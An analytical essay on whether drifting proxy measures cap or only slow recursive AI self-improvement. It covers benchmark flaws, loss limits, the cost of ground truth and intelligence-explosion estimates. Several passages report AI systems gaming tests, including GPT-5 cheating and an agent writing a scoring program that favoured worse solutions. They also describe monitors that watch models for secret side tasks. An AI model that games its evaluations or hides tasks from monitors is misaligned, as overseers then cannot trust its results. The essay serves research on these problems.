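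The recent acceleration is also less certain than it looks on the graph. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but doubts it. The mathematical results from the same period suggest that something did improve, though they also depended on reinforcement learning and on running many agents together.

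Pachocki wants to use loss as a limit as well as a measure. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A company at the limit could still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which does not change the loss. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because a limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Developers could also change the measured loss by organizing training or formatting the evaluation differently.

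David Manheim, who helped devise the four variants of Goodhart's law, pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 36. If one splits it into 40 tokens and the other into 50, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. But each company also tests on its own code, so for now only the trends are comparable.

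Anthropic proposes tracking several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to distort all of these than just one. But the measures will sometimes give conflicting results, and someone will have to decide which one to rely on.

### Users, rivals and new tests

The field's benchmark scores have often been misleading, but its models have still become much better. Part of the reason may be that people outside any one team keep checking the results, whereas a closed loop has to include its own checks.

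Some of those people are users, who bring problems that nobody used to select models. In 2026, mathematicians wrote new research-level problems for a test called First Proof. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model had solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has since contributed to formally verified results on the Navier–Stokes problem. A model can't memorize the answer to an open problem, and a proof checker doesn't reward length or flattery, so successes like these are better evidence of ability than a few more points on an old benchmark. However, most work has no proof checker, and the votes on Chatbot Arena show that users' approval is also a proxy.

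Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's scores. Cohere's researchers exposed the private testing on Arena, and Anthropic's chief science officer published the case against OpenAI's preferred measure. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that Google's own exum put a rival's model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, first. Rivalry is much less useful when competitors benefit from the same flaw. According to Singh and colleagues, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon all gained from private testing, so none of them had much reason to complain about it.

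Copying between teams provides another check. A team that adopts a published method usually works from a description and uses its own code and data, so tricks that depend on the original team's setup tend to get lost, much as the exploits in Bertran and colleagues' experiment did not survive a short prompt. A self-editing agent lacks this filter because it passes on all of its code. The check has probably weakened among the leading AI companies, which now publish few details of their methods.

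New tests come from people who are not competing on them, or who at least agree to let others win. Google kept about 80% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* private and offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the best models still fail, as Rojas described in an earlier article. A closed loop could write its own tests, but METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and the Infinity Machine once wrote a scoring program that gave worse solutions higher scores. Both results come from small trials and may soon be out of date.

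The field also has more time to fix its benchmarks than the developers of a self-improving loop would. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after releasing it, which left researchers time to notice flaws, argue about them and build a successor. At the pace of AIDE²'s main run, a loop would produce more than 6,000 versions of an agent in that period, so its developers would need to find flaws and replace tests much faster than the field has.

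## Whether a drifting measure stops the climb or slows it

Users, rival companies and other research teams give the machine learning field much of its protection against misleading scores. A closed loop has none of these checks unless its developers pay for them or the loop produces its own. Proxy drift could cap self-improvement if such checks become too expensive as systems grow stronger, but it would only slow improvement if developers can keep replacing measures that no longer track progress, perhaps with help from the systems themselves.

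### The argument for a cap

The case for a cap combines five claims:

1. A loop selects only on its proxy.
2. Selection widens the gap between the proxy and true performance.
3. Stronger systems find more exploits.
4. Repairing the proxy takes judgment from outside the loop.
5. That judgment does not scale.

Together they suggest that exploits eventually outrun repairs. From then on, the score keeps rising and true performance does not.

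By definition, a loop selects only on its proxy. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which proposes five laws of self-improvement, adds that the resulting gap between proxy and goal is "unobservable from inside". But developers can give a loop a second measure. In Moser and colleagues' example of a program that gave up slow correct answers for fast ones, one rerun with a longer time limit would have exposed the loss. They therefore recommend a short test in every round and a longer one from time to time. If the loop also selects on the longer test, that test becomes part of the proxy and improves it. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow when programs adapt to the schedule of longer tests.

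Selecting for higher scores usually widens the gap between the score and real improvement, but the gap also widens when progress only slows. For progress to stop, each extra point of score must bring less and less real improvement, until it brings almost none. Theorems about the tails of error distributions show that this can happen when large errors are common enough, but not when errors are independent and normally distributed. AIRA2's agents kept improving on new data over three days.

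Some evidence suggests that strong systems look for exploits. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 cheating in tests. However, a system that can find more exploits won't necessarily use more of them, and gaming became less common during AIDE²'s main run. Stronger systems also make better monitors. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning uncovered the cheating. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which one model watched another for signs of a secret second task. Detection depended on the relative strength of the two models, so a loop that upgrades the monitor along with the agent might keep detection from getting worse.

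In the early evolution experiments, people made all the repairs. Moser and colleagues' main theorem is that no automatic gate that always gives an answer can accept every real improvement and nothing else, which is a reason to expect outside judgment to remain necessary. They also show that a gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time can't exist, because a program could work through every sequence of flips and turn it into an ordinary gate. Hiding the gate's code, they show, makes exploits harder to find but doesn't remove them, and each decision to accept or reject reveals a little about how the gate works.

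The theorem covers all possible programs, though, while a useful gate has to handle only the ones a loop proposes. It also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, though people may not judge any better. A loop can make some repairs itself, as when AIDE² patched a scoring script that crashed. It is harder to tell drift from a change of goals that people have approved. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this as a requirement for systems that revise their own improvement process. A more accurate test of the system can't tell the two apart, because the difference depends on what people decided.

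The claim that outside judgment doesn't scale has the most direct support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 to 400 tasks a day for AI agents.

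But people can tell how well a loop is doing without reviewing everything. A random sample of about 1,000 changes gives the share of bad ones to within about three percentage points, whether the loop has made 100,000 or 10 million. Sampling is much worse at preventing rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Sampling also doesn't help if each change becomes harder to judge as the system gets more capable. The case for a cap therefore depends mostly on how the effort needed for a trustworthy judgment changes.

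### The argument for a tax

A cap applies to a loop that keeps running on the same proxy, but developers can replace the proxy before it stops tracking real progress. Iacob and colleagues tried this with agents that designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. One group of searches scored the designs on walking throughout. The other started with walking and later added larger and larger obstacles. The researchers then tested the final designs on jumping, which neither group had used for scoring. The searches with obstacles averaged 0.365, compared with 0.306 for the others, and used only about 11% more tokens. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them. Five runs per group are too few to establish that changing the task helps.

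Replacing a test can also change what is measured. When METR (2026) updated its time-horizon tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the change worth it for a better task set. A self-improving loop that often replaces its tests would face the same problem. Its developers would need to run old and new versions of the system on both tests to keep their record of progress comparable.

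Improvement may also include better evaluators. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. *MetaRSI / RSI2* concludes that anyone who wants to extend self-improvement to more fields should build verifiers for them.

However, an evaluator that the loop improves needs its own test, such as Iacob and colleagues' ground-truth anchors. Someone outside the loop has to supply the anchors' labels, so a better evaluator lets the loop do more with the same amount of outside judgment but doesn't replace that judgment.

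Lambert's position is close to the view that a drifting measure slows progress without stopping it. Lambert expects AI systems to become central to AI development, but with enough friction that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. One source of friction is that agents are good at optimizing a single number, such as a model's test loss, which may not make the model more useful. The other two are that many similar agents tend to try the same ideas, and that there is competition inside companies for computing power. Only the first involves a drifting measure, so much of Lambert's argument would hold even if the measure were perfect.

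### A model of validity and refresh

A simple model shows when drift acts as a tax and when it acts as a cap. Let the *validity* of a proxy be the share of the next point of score that is real. It starts at 1, each step raises the score by one point, and each step leaves the validity at 90% of its previous value. After n steps, the true gain is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

True performance reaches 6.5 points after 10 steps and 9.9 after 50. It never passes 10, however high the score goes, so a loop that never refreshes its proxy can improve only up to a limit.

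The 10% loss per step is illustrative and probably too high for a well-run loop. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a loop that reused its validation set lost about 6% of its apparent gain over an average of 13 accepted changes. If the changes were equally large and the whole loss came from falling validity, each change reduced validity by about 1%. The cap without a refresh would then be ten times as high. Validity may also level off above zero, in which case drift slows the climb but doesn't stop it, even if nobody refreshes the proxy. If validity falls below zero, further steps do harm, and the loop should stop or refresh the proxy.

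Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, uses a similar quantity, an alignment coefficient ρ that decays as the loop optimizes its proxy. The paper proves that expected performance rises if

ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V))

Here η is the size of each update, and L limits how quickly the slope of performance can change. The other two terms are the signal-to-noise ratios of the part that generates attempts and the part that judges them. If ηL is 0.2 and both ratios are 1, ρ must be above about 0.20, so noise can stop progress while the proxy still has some validity. But with updates one-tenth as large, ρ only has to be above about 0.02, so a loop can often keep improving by making smaller updates. Drift again seems more likely to slow progress than to stop it.

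The inequality is a sufficient condition, so a loop that doesn't satisfy it may still improve. It also assumes that systematic bias in the score is negligible. Metric gaming is a systematic bias, so the result applies better to judges that make random errors than to judges that are being gamed. The paper advises strengthening the judge before the generator, and warns that a model that judges its own work tends to have the same blind spots in both roles.

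### What happens when ground truth gets more expensive

Now suppose the developers can restore validity to 1 by buying fresh ground truth, such as new test problems or expert judgments. Each step costs one unit, and they buy a refresh after every ten steps. In one case, a refresh always costs 10 units. In the other, the first refresh costs 10 units and the price doubles each time, because a more capable system is harder to judge.

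| Cycles of ten steps | Rise in score | True gain | Total cost, flat price | Total cost, doubling price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 6.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 13.0 | 40 | 50 |
| 5 | 50 | 32.6 | 100 | 360 |
| 10 | 100 | 65.1 | 200 | 10,330 |
| 20 | 200 | 130.3 | 400 | about 10.5 million |

If each refresh of the proxy takes the same number of units, drift slows progress but doesn't stop it. The developers use half of the units to refresh the proxy and lose about a third of the apparent gain, but true performance can keep rising indefinitely, by 6.5 points for every 20 units.

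When each refresh requires twice as much spending as the last, drift caps true performance if the developers can spend only a limited amount on one refresh. A limit of 320 units, for example, allows six refreshes, which add 39 points, and the last refreshed proxy can add at most ten more. True performance stops at about 49, however long the loop runs. Doubling the limit allows only one more refresh, which adds 6.5 points.

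If the developers can carry unused units over from week to week, there is no strict cap, but this hardly matters in practice. With 20 new units a week, the first cycle takes one week whether the number of units needed stays flat or doubles each cycle. The tenth still takes one week if the number stays flat, but about five years if it doubles.

A price that rises with capability doesn't always have this effect. It depends on whether the price of ground truth grows faster than the resources available to pay for it. If each refresh costs 10 units more than the one before, ten cycles cost 650 units, which is expensive but manageable. A more capable system may also bring in more money or do some of the checking itself. If the price and income both double every cycle, the loop keeps pace. If the price doubles but income grows by only half each cycle, the tenth refresh takes 13 times as long to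 pay for as the first.

METR's tests suggest how quickly the price might rise. If developers must pay skilled people to do every task in a test, doubling the length of the tasks roughly doubles the cost. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If test tasks lengthened at that rate, the cost of a test with the same number of tasks would grow about eightfold every year. Developers can avoid some of this cost by using tasks that software can score, since they then need people only to measure how long the tasks take.

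### Proofs, software and slow research

Getting ground truth costs far more in some fields than in others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of doing a task with an agent from the cost of checking the result. In its model, an agent takes over a task when using it costs less than a person's wage. People check the result only if the check costs less than the most they will pay and gives an answer soon enough. Suppose an agent writes a report for $5 that used to cost $50, but a proper check costs $80 and the buyer will pay at most $60 for one. The buyer then gets reports that nobody checks. Catalini's essay *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity* applies this reasoning to loops. Every new idea builds on earlier ones, so a loop that produces ideas faster than it can check them accumulates what the essay calls idea debt.

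Mathematics with computer-checked proofs comes closest to keeping the effort of checking constant as the system improves. For example, Moser and colleagues' own paper, from October 2026, includes a version of its three main theorems in Lean 4, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. The effort needed to check a proof depends mostly on its length and form, not on the ability of whoever found it. Unless the checker has a bug, a better prover can't get a false proof past it. New problems are also easy to state, so a loop that improves at proving theorems can get new ground truth almost without limit.

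The checker makes it easy to confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to judge whether those definitions capture what they mean by self-improvement and whether the theorem is worth having. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classical result from 1953. A loop that counted checked theorems would reward a restatement as much as a breakthrough.

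Testing software automatically costs much less than having experts review it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. This figure alone doesn't show whether drift slows progress or stops it. Suppose one agent passes the tests on 40% of problems and its successor passes on 80%. If maintainers accept half of the passing changes from both, the share of usable solutions rises from 20% to 40%, so progress is slower than the test scores suggest but continues. If they accept half from the first agent and a quarter from the second, the share stays at 20% and progress has stopped. To distinguish these cases, a loop's developers would need to have maintainers review changes again as scores rise.

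The effort such reviews take probably rises with the amount of code, but less steeply with the ability of the system that wrote it, since more capable systems can also write clearer code. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal. However, the company's figures for how often Claude completes a coding session successfully come from a Claude judge, which may share the blind spots of the system it judges. For software, a drifting measure seems more likely to slow progress than to stop it, as long as people keep checking samples of the work.

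Self-improvement is most likely to hit a cap in research whose value takes years to confirm. Akhbari defines the true quality of a self-improving system's successor as how much better it is at producing its own successor, which only becomes clear over a long period. Newsroom America, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, cites choosing a new research direction as a case where reinforcement learning is hard to apply because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models still fall short on such open-ended tasks.

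An experiment at Anthropic in April 2026 shows how expensive the final check can be. Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor (0%) and a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. To select methods that work at that scale, the researchers would have had to test many of them there, and each test costs more as the models grow.

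Past decisions with known outcomes offer an easier way to check research judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the answer with the human choice. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model in April 2026. The improvement is meaningful, but the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgment than people, because Anthropic chose moments when the human choice had gone wrong. A back-test like this also covers only the kinds of problem that people have already worked on, and it would eventually become unreliable if a loop used it for selection.

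| Field | Source of ground truth | How its price changes | Likely effect of drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer-checked proofs | A proof checker | Nearly flat for correctness | Very small tax |
| Software | Tests, then maintainers and users | Rises with the amount of code | Tax |
| Slow research | Full-scale trials and later results | Rises with scale, and often takes years | Possibly a cap |

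### What drift means for an intelligence explosion

An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. A tax would delay or weaken one, while a cap could prevent it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to determine whether one has begun. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Mowshowitz concludes that full self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues. Outsiders can't check much of this because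 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public estimate relies heavily on indexes of general capability, which are proxies too. If the real share of each gain has stayed constant, the estimated acceleration is still correct. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. If 80% of each gain is real, true progress has doubled from 8 points a year to 16. If the real share has fallen from 80% to 60%, true progress has risen only from 8 points to 12, a factor of 1.5. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on whether the real share of the index's gains has changed since 2024.

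*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in the capability index came with a large rise in useful labour. If that is right, the index can't have drifted far from usefulness yet. Davidson is less sure about the second stage, since researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. He sees only a moderate increase in the chance of an explosion.

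Anthropic argues that acceleration could compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI can do more and more of that work. However, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that open-ended self-improvement still runs into limits, partly because nobody can verify judgments about what to work on and what counts as better. It recommends watching whether AI systems become reliable evaluators of open-ended research, instead of watching benchmark scores.

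Even developers who can afford unlimited ground truth may have to wait for it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months. If every round also needs a six-month trial to find out whether the new system is better, the rounds take 18 months, then 12, then 9, and never less than six. Progress could still be very fast, because each round might bring a larger improvement than the last. Developers could shorten the wait with quick tests that predict the trial's results, but they would have to keep checking those tests against full trials as the systems changed.
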